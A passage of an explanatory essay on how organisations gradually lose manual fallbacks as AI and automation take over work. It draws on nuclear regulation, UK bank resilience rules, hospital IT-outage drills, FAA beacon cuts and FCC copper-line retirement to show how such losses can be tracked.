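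A later simulation study, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduced his pattern of drift in a range of scenarios. The model was built on his assumptions, so the result shows that they are enough to produce drift but not that real organisations behave this way. A proper test would measure manual capacity in many offices over several years and check whether it falls faster where the pressure to cut costs is greater. Until then, his account is a good reason to keep a running total of changes, but it can't be used to forecast when the total will become dangerous.

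### Counting how much of a process is automated

*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), by three researchers at the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander, is one recent attempt to keep such a total. It proposes a procedure for deciding which jobs to automate. The procedure first checks whether automation would cut costs by at least 15 percent, then scores four risks from 0 to 1: lost expertise, reduced resilience, exposure to regulation, and damage to trust. A score of 0.70 or more on any of them rules out full automation.

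A job that passes all four tests then faces a composite check, which takes a weighted average of the scores:

0.30 × expertise + 0.25 × resilience + 0.30 × regulation + 0.15 × trust.

If the composite score is 0.60 or more, a human must supervise the AI system. A job that scores 0.65 on every risk passes each separate test but still needs supervision because of its composite score. The composite check therefore catches several moderate risks in one job, but it does not add up changes across jobs or over time.

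For that, the researchers define the automation density of a process P:

ρ(P) = (minutes of work in the automated subtasks) ÷ (minutes of work in all subtasks).

The minutes are each subtask's average handling time. A density of 0.80 or more triggers an "automation debt" warning, unless regulation requires a human in at least one subtask.

Their example is a loan application with five subtasks that take about the same time: scanning documents, verifying identity, fetching a credit report, scoring the application and generating an offer. If the bank automates all five, the density is 1.00 and the warning appears, even though each subtask passed its own tests. In a second version, the law requires a human to supervise the scoring, for example so that the bank can explain a refusal. The density is then 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80, which still reaches the threshold, but the legal requirement cancels the warning.

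That exception is hard to defend as a test for a fallback. A person who supervises the scoring may be unable to verify an identity or generate an offer, and may not even be able to score an application without the AI system's output. The exception also applies however high the density is. If the required review takes one minute of a 100-minute process, the density is 0.99 and the warning stays off. If the bank had chosen to have the same person do the same review without a legal requirement, the warning would appear. A legal requirement does make it harder for a manager to abolish the job quietly, but it does not establish that the person in the job could keep the process running.

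The measure performs worse in the claims office. The AI system handles every claims task from the beginning, so the density is 1.00 whether both manual routes work or neither does. None of the five changes alters it, because they remove the means of doing the work by hand without changing the automated tasks. Density shows how much of a process an organisation does not currently operate manually, although Rodríguez Arias and colleagues describe it as showing how much the organisation can no longer operate manually. A measure of the loss of a fallback would need, as its numerator, the minutes of work that nobody could take over in time.

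The time a step takes is also a poor guide to its importance. Confirming a customer's cover may take one minute of an hour's work, but the office cannot safely pay anyone without it.

The density's weights are at least measurable, but the earlier scores that decide whether a subtask counts as automated depend on expert judgement. The researchers chose the weights and thresholds for these scores by consensus within their lab, did not fit them to outcomes, and have no validation results yet. Under their formulas, a manual fallback has little influence, lowering the resilience risk by about 0.10 and the composite score by about 0.025. They scored two jobs that had no manual fallback. A loan-approval job had a resilience risk of 0.61 and passed the resilience test, while a job handling computer incidents had a risk of 0.82 and failed. Adding a fallback would lower the risks to about 0.51 and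 0.72, which would not change either result.

The procedure also includes a projection in which the resilience risk falls by 0.02 a year as AI systems become more reliable. Over five years, that would cancel out the loss of the manual fallback. The researchers have not yet built this projection into their software.

### How nuclear regulators track the total

The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), or Regulatory Guide 1.174, deals with accumulation more directly. It applies when a nuclear plant operator asks to change its licence terms and supports the request with a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often combinations of failures would lead to an accident. One of its main measures is the expected frequency of reactor core damage.

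| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it without requiring a calculated total |
| Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is shown to be below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

The middle row limits each change and also sets a fixed limit on the total, which the 10 percent rule in the claims office lacked. The top row has a possible gap, because a hundred changes that each add just under 1 in 1,000,000 would together add almost 1 in 10,000. The guide partly closes this gap by telling operators to concentrate on reducing the risk if there are signs that the total is already well above 1 in 10,000. It also asks them to track the cumulative effect of their changes.

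Ideally, the risk assessment includes every earlier change. If it doesn't, the NRC wants the operator to list the missing changes it has submitted for approval, with the calculated effect of each, the equipment and procedures involved, and any commitments that helped to justify it. In the claims office, a fault tree from before the second change would still include the adjusters' brokers' list, so the field route would appear to survive if a reviewer used that tree to check the fifth change.

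The record of commitments would help even without a fault tree. The office approved the second change because adjusters could phone someone with access to the legacy system. If the reviewer had recorded that condition, a search for "legacy system" before the fifth change would have found it.

When an operator combines several changes in one request and any of them increases the risk, the guide calls for an assessment of each change and of the whole package. The package should not create significant new cut sets, and the operator should not offset a higher risk from likely events with a lower risk from unlikely ones. By the same reasoning, the claims office could not justify weakening its preparations for ordinary outages by improving its plan for an earthquake.

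The guide is voluntary and does not cover changes that operators may make without the NRC's approval. Most changes in the claims office would be of that kind, since few organisations require a risk review to delete a template or withdraw an unused access right. The office also has no failure statistics comparable to a reactor's. It could still keep a simpler record, with one line for each approved change listing the parts affected, the manual capacity left and any condition the approval relied on. An agent could add that line whenever it files a change request, and read the earlier lines before filing the next.

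## Finding which procedures, people and systems serve as fallbacks

A running record of changes protects only the fallbacks that somebody has listed, and few organisations have such a list. The things that would serve as fallbacks are usually labelled as something else. In 2020, a hospital in the Cleveland Clinic's network lost its connection to the other hospitals after a ransomware attack. According to *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*, a white paper on radiology and radiation therapy, the hospital's radiologists wrote orders on paper, saved images to CDs and DVDs, read them on the scanners' own screens, and communicated by phone and fax. An asset register would probably have listed the fax machines and disc burners as old office equipment.

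A fallback can also be a contract or a separate control system. *Resilienz gegen IT-Angriffe an Kliniken* (Pfenninger, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ulm University Hospital in Germany prepared for a total IT failure. The hospital cannot sterilise instruments without its network, so it contracted a neighbouring hospital to do it in an outage. It also had about 170 emergency phones run by an outside company. Its building controls would keep working because they had their own control system, but the hospital planned to move them onto servers in the main network. After that ordinary modernisation project, a total IT failure would disable the building controls too.

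Some fallbacks exist only in people's memories. Larsen, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime*, interviewed staff at two American hospitals that had lost all their computer systems to ransomware in 2016. The nurses had received no formal training in working without computers and relied on senior colleagues who had worked there before electronic records. Those colleagues also had their own patients and became overloaded. No system records who remembers how to run a ward on paper, so an early-retirement scheme could remove this fallback without any change request to the IT department.

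Old logins can also serve as fallbacks. A local administrator account that nobody has used for two years is a security risk, but it may also be the only way into a server when the company's central login service is down.

### Why disuse is weak evidence

Suppose the hospital pharmacy has a procedure for dispensing from printed charts when the network fails, and staff have needed it once in three years. An agent looking for pages to archive finds that nobody has opened this one for 90 days. If nobody needs the procedure, 90 quiet days are certain. If staff need it on average once in three years, the formula used for the hospital manager's trial still gives a 0.92 chance of 90 quiet days. The two cases look almost the same in the log. If the agent began by thinking it equally likely that the procedure was needed or not, the chance that it is needed should now be

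0.92 ÷ (0.92 + 1) ≈ 0.48.

After 90 days of disuse, the estimate has fallen from 50 to 48 percent. It would fall to 42 percent after a year and 27 percent after three years.

Disuse is much better evidence that an item is unneeded when the item is for everyday work than when it is a fallback. If staff who needed a page would open it every week, 90 days without a visit nearly proves that they don't need it. The agent therefore has to know how often people would use an item if they needed it, and a usage log doesn't contain that. The log also doesn't record people who work from a printed copy.

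### Records an agent can read

Other records can suggest that an item matters only when something fails.

| Record | What an agent can learn from it | What it may not find there |
|---|---|---|
| Service map, showing which systems depend on which | Which systems call the item today | Links that people make by phone or on paper, or only during an outage |
| Incident records | What staff used the last time a service failed | Workarounds nobody wrote down, and failures that have not happened yet |
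| On-call rotas | Who should respond, and whether the role is vacant | Whether those people can still do the work |
| Access lists | Dormant accounts with unusual powers, and groups such as the one for the manual refills queue | Why somebody granted the access |
| Continuity plans | Which procedures the organisation officially relies on | Informal fallbacks, and whether the official ones work |
| Links between documents | Which runbooks mention the item | Printed copies, and references to the item by an older name |

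Incident records are the most direct evidence, but they are sparse. For *Implications of electronic health record downtime* (2017), Larsen, Fong and colleagues searched 80,381 patient safety reports and found 76 that explicitly described a safety event during an outage of the records system. In 46 percent of these, the downtime procedures were missing or staff had not followed them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *5 study insights into patient safety events when EHRs go down*. Only 27.6 percent indicated that the procedures had worked. These figures probably make fallbacks look worse than they are, because people file safety reports when something has gone wrong. An agent that searches such reports for proof that a fallback is useful will have the same problem, because people may not have filed reports when the fallback worked smoothly.

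People also keep poor records of manual work. After the 2016 attack, Larsen and colleagues could not use any of the paper records from one of the two hospitals because too much was missing.

Continuity plans have other kinds of gaps. When Ulm University Hospital began its preparations, only one of 60 units had a written plan for an IT outage. Where plans do exist, there may be too many. Staff in the American hospitals complained that outdated downtime procedures were kept alongside the current ones, and deleting the outdated ones would have strengthened the fallback. An agent also has to check where a plan is stored. *When all computers shut down*, an account of a cyberattack on a general hospital, notes that emails and contact lists on the hospital's own IT platforms were no longer available. An agent searching on a normal day would have found the contact list and counted it as present.

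The agent can fill some of these gaps by asking people, starting with those who did the job before the AI system took over. The hospital in Ulm did this over eight months, working out where every department depended on IT and what it could do instead, and the share of units with a plan rose from 1.7 to 86.7 percent. Pfenninger and colleagues thought this work did more for the hospital's resilience than the exercise that followed. An agent could search the six kinds of record in the table within minutes, but much of what Ulm needed was not yet in any record.

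### The map that British banks and insurers must draw

British financial regulators require a similar inventory. The rules took effect in March 2022, and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational resilience* explains what the regulator expects of banks and insurers. A firm begins with a fairly short list of important business services, meaning services to outside users that could endanger the firm, its policyholders or the financial system if disrupted. Internal functions such as payroll are not on the list, but the firm has to include them in its analysis if an important service depends on them.

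For each service, the firm sets an impact tolerance, the most disruption it can accept. This always includes a length of time, and the firm may combine it with a minimum volume of service, for example that the service must not run below a certain percentage of normal capacity for more than a day. The regulators use different criteria for the limit. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Building operational resilience* sets it at the first point where disruption would cause intolerable harm to consumers or a risk to market integrity. In one of the Prudential Regulation Authority's examples, a firm that holds securities for customers would reach that point after six hours, but would not endanger its own soundness until after eight. The firm can meet both limits by planning for the shorter one.

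The firm then maps the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that each service needs. If the insurer in the earlier example treated emergency payments as an important service, its map for that service should include the loss adjusters, the cheque account and the legacy system.

The Prudential Regulation Authority tells firms to assume that a disruption will happen, however unlikely, when they set a tolerance. This avoids the mistake in the hospital manager's 90-day trial. The regulator also counts a service as outside its tolerance if the service keeps running but its data cannot be trusted.

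The mapping is less suited to catching small changes. Firms must update the map every year, or sooner after a significant change, and none of the five changes in the claims office looked significant to the person who requested it. A map of how the service runs on an ordinary day would also leave out the manual routes, because the AI system does all the work. The regulator does ask firms to consider what would happen if a resource became unavailable. To find the fallbacks, the insurer has to ask this about the AI system and then map what people would use in its place.

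### Shelby's tiers

In *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), Jonathan Shelby, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposes the AI Resilience Framework to extend these rules to AI. Under it, a firm lists the AI components behind each important service and sorts them into tiers. It then decides how inaccurate a component may become before it counts as failed, arranges and tests fallbacks, and adds up how much it depends on each AI provider.

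The tiers combine how critical a component is with how easily the firm could do without it. A component is "substitutable" if another model or provider could replace it with acceptable effort. It is "degradable" if the service could revert in time to a reduced or non-AI route, such as a manual process. If neither is possible, it is "irreducible".

| Tier | Component | What Shelby recommends |
|---|---|---|
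| 1 | Highly critical and irreducible | Inform the board, plan an exit, and work to make it replaceable |
| 2 | Highly critical, but degradable or substitutable | Rehearse the fallback regularly |
| 3 | Less critical and irreducible | Watch that it does not spread into critical services |
| 4 | Less critical and substitutable | Apply ordinary monitoring and change control |

One of Shelby's examples is a payments firm that replaces a rules engine for monitoring transactions with a machine-learning model. If the firm has switched off the old engine and has no other fallback, the model is in Tier 1. Keeping a maintained set of fallback rules could move the same model to Tier 2. In another example, an AI assistant that answers customers' questions is in Tier 2 because a staffed contact centre could take over. The danger is that managers will be tempted to cut the centre below the size it would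 need to take over.

Shelby's central claim is that a fallback "documented but not resourced is not a control". The manual route needs staff who can work without the AI and who practise often enough to keep that ability. If the firm has dismantled the manual process or let it decay, Shelby calls the fallback "fictional" and classifies the component as irreducible, however the firm's register lists it.

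A move from Tier 2 to Tier 1 would be a clear warning to an agent that a change removes a fallback, but the tiers are too coarse to show every loss. The claims office would stay in Tier 2 through its first four changes, even though its margin fell from 2 to 1 and a manual route stopped working. If the insurer could also switch to another AI provider, it would stay in Tier 2 even after the fifth change, with no manual route left. That might be acceptable, unless both providers depend on the same data centre.

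The framework is a proposal with three invented cases, and nobody has reported results from using it in a firm. Shelby describes the sorting as qualitative and suggests that a later version could score the time and effort a replacement would take. He also concedes that a firm will struggle to monitor a model it reaches through an outside provider, which may change the version without notice.

### What a drill should measure

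A drill is the most direct way to find out whether a fallback works. It should measure how long people take to complete the first case, how many they then complete per hour, and how many errors they make. The results are most informative if the organisers pick ordinary staff at random and give them a busy day's work.

AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, covers how to prepare for the failure of AI agents. It advises companies to rank the processes that depend on agents by the damage an outage would cause, and to write runbooks for the most critical processes first. A runbook should give the manual steps, access credentials, main and backup contacts, expected completion times, and conditions for starting manual work and returning to automation. The company should store it where staff can read it when the agents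 are down, and keep offline copies. Staff should talk through the steps every three months and carry them out in a test environment twice a year.

The guidance presents no data to support those intervals. One of its sample triggers is an error rate above 50 percent for 15 minutes, which an AI system that mishandled one prescription in ten would never reach. The error rate also leaves out errors that nobody detects. This is why Shelby wants firms to define an unacceptable level of wrong answers in advance and check for it.

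Small, frequent tests can find faults that a yearly exercise would miss. In *What Goes Up, Must Come Down*, Lyon, Jones and colleagues (2023) describe procedures at a four-hospital health district in Sydney. At least every six months, assessors run a drill in three or more randomly chosen units, asking randomly chosen staff to find the downtime kit, log in to the backup computer, look up a patient's medicines and print the medication record. Staff also check the backup computers every day. These checks revealed that, about once a week, the backup software on some computer in the district had failed to update. A nurse who relied on that computer in an outage could have printed an outdated list of medicines.

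Such tests measure access rather than capacity, as did a far more elaborate drill at Yongin Severance Hospital in South Korea. Bae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training*, had 60 staff guide seven simulated patients through a virtual copy of the hospital while its records system was supposedly down. Every patient got through in 25 to 47 minutes. The hospital normally has about 3,500 outpatient visits a day, so the drill barely tested whether staff could keep up. All 60 participants had also taken part in the previous year's drill.

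The Korean drill assumed that the internal network still worked, and the emergency prescription program ran on the hospital's messaging system. Yet Bae and colleagues cite a Dutch study of 39 IT failures that disrupted emergency care, 85 percent of which began with internal network or software errors. The drill still found specific defects, such as the emergency program's lack of codes to tell laboratory, pharmacy and radiology orders apart.

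In May 2022, a hospital in Ulm rehearsed a 72-hour network outage, compressed into three hours. In the pharmacy, radiology department and clinical laboratory, a second shift worked on paper and with equipment that simulated separation from the network, next to colleagues who were treating real patients. Emergency phones had unreliable reception in parts of the buildings, and a planned video conference never took place because too many of the phones could not connect to the internet. Pfenninger and colleagues concluded that departments should expect to manage only a quarter to a third of their normal work during an outage. They judged that the blood bank, which still worked mainly on paper, did best. They warned that hidden faults may remain, because the hospital could not switch off its real network without endangering patients.

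The Sydney district took its records system down for a planned eight-hour upgrade that began at 10 pm on a Friday. During the outage, staff gave patients about 2,700 doses of medication, and nobody reported a major incident. But the district had chosen a quiet period, trained people beforehand and brought in extra staff. Even so, 51 percent of the 83 employees who answered a survey had not known about the online downtime resources, and some staff used the paper forms poorly because they lacked training.

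### What happened in a real outage

The American hospitals had no such warning in 2016. All systems were down for about 48 hours and came back gradually over the next 48. Regular reviews had found the hospitals compliant with the relevant regulations, and their IT disaster plans were on file. The laboratory had held some drills, but the emergency department had never held a comprehensive one.

Larsen and colleagues found that laboratory tests for the emergency department took an average of 20 minutes longer during the outage than in the same period a year earlier, an increase of 62 percent. The delay was 8 minutes for a common blood count and 36 minutes for magnesium. Four of the 15 types of test appeared faster, but those results came from very few samples.

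The true delays were probably much longer. Staff rarely recorded when they reported a result to the doctor, so the figures only cover the time until the analyser printed it. Interviewees described delays of several hours. Some employees remembered only half of the downtime procedure and improvised the rest, which caused more trouble when the next shift took over.

The laboratory also could not have kept up, however well its staff had practised. It can process about 6,000 tests an hour, of which 15 percent, or 900, need a person. Without automation, all 6,000 would need one, and Larsen and colleagues say that no hospital could staff a laboratory for that. The fallback depended on doctors ordering fewer tests, just as the British flight-plan fallback depended on fewer flights. But the doctors did not know this and ordered as usual. A drill confined to the laboratory would not have revealed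 the problem, because it would not have included the doctors.

### Switching an item off to see who complains

When nobody knows whether an old system is still needed, engineers sometimes disconnect it to find out. An article from the software company Red Hat describes a 30-day process for retiring servers that includes a "Scream" test, in which staff unplug the server from the network for two weeks to see if anyone complains. The writer calls the test effective, and has had to reverse some retirements so that people could recover files.

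The test works well for finding hidden users who need the server every day. A report that somebody runs once every 90 days has about a 16 percent chance of falling within a given two weeks, and the pharmacy procedure that staff need once in three years has about a 1.3 percent chance. In the claims office, a two-week test of the legacy system would almost certainly have drawn no complaints, because the adjusters use it only when the AI system is down.

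The insurer could get a better answer by holding a drill during those two weeks. Adjusters acting as if the AI system had failed would phone the office to confirm a customer's cover and learn that nobody could look it up. The combined test still finds only the users who take part in the drill, so the drill should include people outside the department that owns the system.

Google has looked for missing fallbacks by deliberately switching off a service. *Why Google Crashes their own Service* explains that Chubby, an internal service, failed so rarely that other teams built software that could not work without it. Its engineers began to schedule outages, which showed those teams where they depended on Chubby. The hospital equivalent would be to stop the AI system for an hour and let the clerks process real refills. This would test the queue, the access rights and the instructions together,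 but it would delay some patients' refills.

Disconnecting a possible fallback is risky because the AI system might fail during the test. The organisation needs to be able to restore the item within the tolerable outage. Somebody can plug a server back in within minutes, but the claims office could not safely test its right to upload payment files this way, because the bank would take too long to restore it.

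## Rules that require a check before a fallback is retired

In some industries, an organisation that wants to retire something must first show that the loss is acceptable, rather than rely on users to complain, as happens when someone unplugs a server to see who needs it. American regulators run such checks for nuclear plants, radio navigation and telephone networks, and each requires a different kind of proof.

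### Nuclear plants: does the change affect a credited function?

Under 10 CFR 50.59, *Changes, tests, and experiments* (eCFR), the operator of an American nuclear plant may change the plant without the NRC's permission if the change meets the rule's criteria. The rule covers any addition, modification or removal that affects a design function, the way staff perform or control that function, or the analysis showing that the function will work.

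The reference point is the plant's final safety analysis report, in which the company running the plant describes it and shows that it can cope with specified accidents. The report also covers procedures, including the actions the analysis assumes operators will take, which engineers call "credited" actions, and how quickly they will take them. If the analysis assumes an operator will open a valve within 20 minutes, the rule applies to deleting that step from the procedure and to any change that would delay it to 40 minutes.

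Plants usually follow NEI 96-07, the industry's guidance on the rule, which begins with a quick screening. NEI argues that a change with no link to the functions credited in the safety analysis cannot need the NRC's approval, so plants should screen it out without a full evaluation. Under a definition quoted in an NRC document, even equipment that is not safety-grade performs a design function if its failure could harm a more important design function.

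A change that survives the screening goes through eight criteria. The operator needs a licence amendment if the change would cause more than a minimal increase in any of these:

- the frequency of an accident
- the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions
- the consequences of an accident
- the consequences of a malfunction.

A change also needs NRC approval if it makes possible a new type of accident or a malfunction with a different result, exceeds or alters a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material, or departs from the approved method of analysis. The plant's own staff apply these criteria, and if they decide a change does not need approval, they must record why. The NRC receives a summary at least every two years, so it may learn of a change long after the plant has made it.

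As written, the rule covers automation that replaces a manual action. In a draft on digital equipment, NEI (2016) gave the example of a plant where operators control feedwater flow by hand and a new system would control it automatically. NEI treated this switch as a fundamental change in how the function is performed, whether or not the new system is digital. NRC staff, however, pointed out that the screening section of NEI 96-07 applied the idea of a fundamental change only to procedures. Under other draft guidance published by the NRC, new software does not count as an adverse effect merely because it is software.

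Even if the screening sends the feedwater change on to be evaluated against the eight criteria, none of them covers whether people could still control the flow by hand. If the automatic system is more reliable and the safety analysis never credited manual control as a backup, the change could pass all eight and the plant could remove the manual controls. The criterion about malfunctions with a different result offers some protection, because software can fail in ways that a person would not. NEI (2020) also tells plants to consider the effects of combining the functions of separate devices in one during a digital upgrade.

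### Guidance written for the opposite change

The NRC has separate guidance, *Guidance for the Review of Changes to Human Actions* (NUREG-1764), which its staff use when an operator requests approval for a change that affects human actions. The latest revision the NRC listed in August 2026 dates from 2007.

The guidance distinguishes three effects on people. They may take on a new action, such as one that automation used to perform, or have to change how they perform one they already do. An existing action may also stay the same while its demands change, for example because there is less time. The guidance has no category for an action that people stop performing.

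The NRC's guidance mainly covers the reverse of fallback removal, in which manual action replaces automatic action, because that was the problem the NRC was trying to solve. Most safety systems start automatically, and in the 1990s plants were proposing to rely on operators instead, often because equipment had failed or did not perform as the analysis assumed. *Proposed Approach for Reviewing Changes to Risk-Important Human Actions* (Higgins and O'Hara, 2000), an early version of the guidance, uses this kind of change as its example. A reviewer could still raise the loss of a manual action when examining how a plant divides work between people and machines, since that review covers the staff's duty to notice when automation fails.

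The guidance's requirements would suit a fallback well. For the most important actions, the plant must analyse the task, check staffing, update procedures and training, and then have the people who will do the job demonstrate it. More than one crew should take part, the plant should consider its minimum crew, and crews should demonstrate control-room actions on the training simulator. The guidance requires all this when a plant gives people a job, but has no matching requirement for when the plant removes one.

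The NRC also has a way to measure what such a loss would cost. To decide how closely to review an action, analysts assume that people always fail at it and recalculate the expected frequency of core damage. The result is the "risk achievement worth":

RAW = (ΔCDF + CDF) ÷ CDF

CDF is the core damage frequency with the proposed change in place, and ΔCDF is the increase in that frequency if people always fail at the action. Assuming that people always fail is the same as assuming that nobody can perform the action, so the formula works equally well for an action that a plant wants to remove.

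However, the score depends on how reliable the automation is. Suppose a plant needs an emergency pump once in ten years, and its expected rate of core damage from other causes is 2 accidents per 100,000 years. If the automatic start fails, operators start the pump by hand nine times in ten. If they fail too, the core is damaged.

| Chance that the automatic start fails | Accidents per 100,000 years with operators | Without operators | RAW |
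|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.01 | 2.1 | 1.04 |

With the better automatic start, removing the operators adds less than one accident per million years. That is a sound reason to remove them if the figure of 1 in 100,000 is right. If the true figure is 1 in 1,000, removing them quadruples the accident rate.

An action missing from the risk model gets no score. Under the guidance, analysts can provisionally give it the lightest review, because its absence generally implies that it is not significant. The guidance also includes a warning that a new action may be highly significant even though nobody has analysed it. Both statements are reasonable for a reactor, whose operators have studied its risks for decades. An agent at the hospital has no such model, and would be wrong to treat the refills queue as unimportant because it appears in no risk assessment.

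In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting plants use risk figures to show that a change meets the 50.59 criteria, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Plants that chose this option would also consider safety margins and defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection. The NRC's chairman expected the commission to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The option could reveal the loss of a manual action if the risk model includes that action, but it could also make more removals look negligible as automation improves.

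### Radio beacons: does enough of the network survive?

The FAA took a different approach to VOR (very high frequency omnidirectional range) beacons, the ground beacons that pilots used before satellite navigation. An aircraft's receiver uses a VOR's radio signal to work out the aircraft's direction from the beacon. Most aircraft now navigate by GPS, but GPS signals are weak, and jamming can block them over a wide area.

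In 2016 the FAA published a plan to reduce the network from about 900 VORs to about 590, which it calls the Minimum Operational Network. It first aimed to finish in 2025 and later moved the date to 2030. The remaining beacons have to meet two conditions across the contiguous United States:

- an aircraft at 5,000 feet above the ground can receive a VOR signal almost everywhere
- wherever it is, there is an airport within 100 nautical miles where it can land by instruments without GPS.

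The cuts exclude the western mountains, where terrain blocks signals and the FAA planned to leave the existing beacons and routes in place.

The beacons can be further apart than before because the FAA extended the distance at which pilots may rely on many of them. At 5,000 feet, the limit rose from 40 to 70 nautical miles. Where hills do not block the signal, each of these beacons now covers about three times the area it did before.

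To test the removal of a beacon, a planner takes it off the map and looks for places where an aircraft at 5,000 feet would no longer receive a signal. The planner also checks whether any of the designated airports needs that beacon for its approach. If only beacons A and B cover a valley, the FAA can remove either but not both, so once A is removed, the planner has to test B on a map without A. The FAA avoided much of this problem by choosing the whole network of beacons to keep before it began switching the others off. It still has to deal with the routes that pass over each closing beacon, and it proposes changes to them for public comment before the beacon closes.

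This design prevents the gradual loss that the claims office suffered, because the minimum stays the same however many beacons have closed. The network has to get aircraft safely to an airport, but it doesn't have to keep airlines on schedule. Similarly, British controllers kept flights safe in August 2023 while passengers waited.

The conditions concern signals and airports, but a pilot also needs a working receiver and some practice using it. The FAA allows aircraft with a suitable type of GPS receiver to fly without any VOR equipment. If more owners choose to do so, fewer aircraft will be able to use the fallback, even though the coverage map stays the same. The conditions also set no minimum number of aircraft that controllers must be able to handle at once if GPS fails over a busy region.

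### Telephones: is there an adequate replacement?

American telephone companies want to retire their copper lines, which are expensive to maintain and too slow for modern internet service. AT&T has said it spends $6 billion a year on its copper network, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Approved to Discontinue Service at More Than 30% of Copper Footprint* (2026). A company needs permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before it discontinues, reduces or impairs telephone service to a community.

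The FCC's *Reducing Barriers to Network Improvements and Service Changes* (2026), which rewrote the conditions, describes the earlier ones. From 2016, a company could get quick approval by passing the Adequate Replacement Test. It had to show that a replacement offered substantially similar network infrastructure and service quality, met the rules on 911 calls, and worked with important devices such as alarms and medical monitors. The FCC then approved the application automatically on the 31st day unless its staff intervened. A company that could not pass the test could still apply, but not for quick approval.

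Companies hardly used this test. The FCC received the first application nearly eight years after adopting it, and AT&T spent several months on the required performance measurements before filing. An alternative test, introduced in 2018, required the company to offer internet-based telephone service without a broadband subscription, and a competitor to offer a further alternative. The FCC found that companies had used the alternative test eight times in almost seven years.

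In 2025 the FCC loosened both tests for two years. A company could now combine several services to meet the three requirements, so that no single replacement had to meet them all, and it no longer had to follow the prescribed measurements. The requirement to work with older alarms and medical devices expired the same year. The order of March 2026 replaced both tests with a list. A company qualifies for the fast track if customers throughout the area can get at least one of these:

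- internet-based telephone service over a network that its provider owns or leases
- mobile service that reaches 5 megabits per second for downloads and 1 for uploads on the national coverage map
- telephone service funded by one of the FCC's newer rural subsidy programmes
- the company's own alternative, if it has been available for 60 days and performs similarly in the company's internal tests
- another company's widely available service, if public information indicates similar performance.

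The last two must also support 911 calls. Companies can rely on different services in different places, and the FCC refused to make them name the replacement for each address because it considered that too great a burden.

The order also gives every company automatic approval after 31 days, where some previously had to wait 60. Customers have 15 days to object. In the five years before the order, FCC staff removed 11 applications from automatic approval, nine of them because of a government shutdown, and later approved all 11. The check may still have been useful, since companies with weak cases may never have applied. The FCC thought the old tests had discouraged applications.

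The order's new rules were due to take effect on 20 May 2026, but the FCC has delayed several sections indefinitely, including those containing the fast track and the old replacement test. Companies have been able to use the 2025 waivers in the meantime.

In September the FCC declined to automatically approve a Verizon copper retirement request after local governments and others questioned whether replacements were available (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Needs More Time to Look at Verizon Copper Retirement*). It approved the request two months later for nine states (Neenan, 2026, *After Extended Review, FCC Approves Verizon Copper Retirement in Nine States*).

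California does not accept mobile coverage as readily as the FCC does. The FCC approved AT&T's plan to close 360 exchanges in the state that serve more than 184,000 homes and 15,000 businesses. In November, it ruled that the state could not stop the plan. Neenan (2026), in *California Mulling its Options After FCC Partially Blocks State Copper Rules*, reports that the state and several other groups have challenged the March order in court, including industry groups that want retirement to be even easier.

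### When the replacement was already there

The dispute in California is about whether a mobile phone is as good as a landline. A household that already has both faces a further problem. While it has both, it can use either one when the other fails. After the copper line closes, the FCC counts the mobile service as the replacement, but the household already had that service, so its margin falls from 2 to 1. This is a masked removal, even though the application would be accurate in describing the customer's remaining service as adequate.

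The two services may also fail for different reasons, which makes the loss greater. Opponents told the FCC that copper telephones keep working in a power cut. The FCC replied that this is not always true, because storms bring down the poles that carry the lines. It said that fibre and mobile networks withstand bad weather better than old copper, and that internet-based telephones work in a power cut if the internet service is running and the customer has a backup battery.

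The FCC may well be right that the newer networks fail less often, but the order does not estimate how often the fallback would work when the main service is down. Someone deciding whether to give up a fallback needs to know both. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, and the Communications Workers of America, a union, noted that mobile service can deteriorate in an emergency, because phones share each antenna and many people call at once.

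The alarm industry told the FCC that about five million installed alarm panels still dial out over a telephone line. It asked the FCC to require replacement services to carry the panels' signals reliably. The FCC refused, partly because a company cannot control how another provider sets up its network, and partly because alarm makers had known for almost a decade that the old requirement would expire.

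The order is stricter about the circuits that connect emergency call centres. At least 90 days before applying to close a service that supports them, a company must give the 911 authorities and their suppliers a contact who can coordinate the change. Its application must list the providers it has worked with and the dates. This finds dependencies that the company's own records may not show. The FCC declined to presume that a request for more time is reasonable when a circuit still carries emergency calls and has no alternative, but it expects the parties to agree on reasonable extensions.

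### What an agent could apply from records

The three checks call for different records.

| | Nuclear plant | Radio beacons | Telephone service |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the check | A change that affects something in the safety report | A plan to close a beacon | An application to end a service |
| What has to be true | Risk rises minimally at most, and no new kind of failure appears | Signal coverage and landing options stay above the minimum | Customers can get a listed replacement |
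| Who decides | The plant's operator, or the NRC if a criterion is met | The FAA | The FCC, whose silence for 31 days means approval |
| Main evidence | A written evaluation | Coverage maps and a list of airports | Coverage maps and the company's own statements |

The beacon check is the easiest to automate because its minimum is already stated in numbers. An agent needs only an up-to-date map and a list of what remains. In the claims office, the minimum of 120 claims a day would block only the last of the five changes. A requirement for two manual routes with no part in common would block the second change, which made both routes depend on the legacy system.

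An agent can do the nuclear screening from records if they describe the fallback. If the insurer's continuity plan listed the adjusters' check of cover against the brokers' list, an agent could find this check and send the change for evaluation. If the plan described only the AI system, the agent would screen out all five changes as irrelevant to any listed function. The later evaluation is harder to automate because somebody has to judge whether an increase in risk is minimal and whether a new kind of failure is possible.

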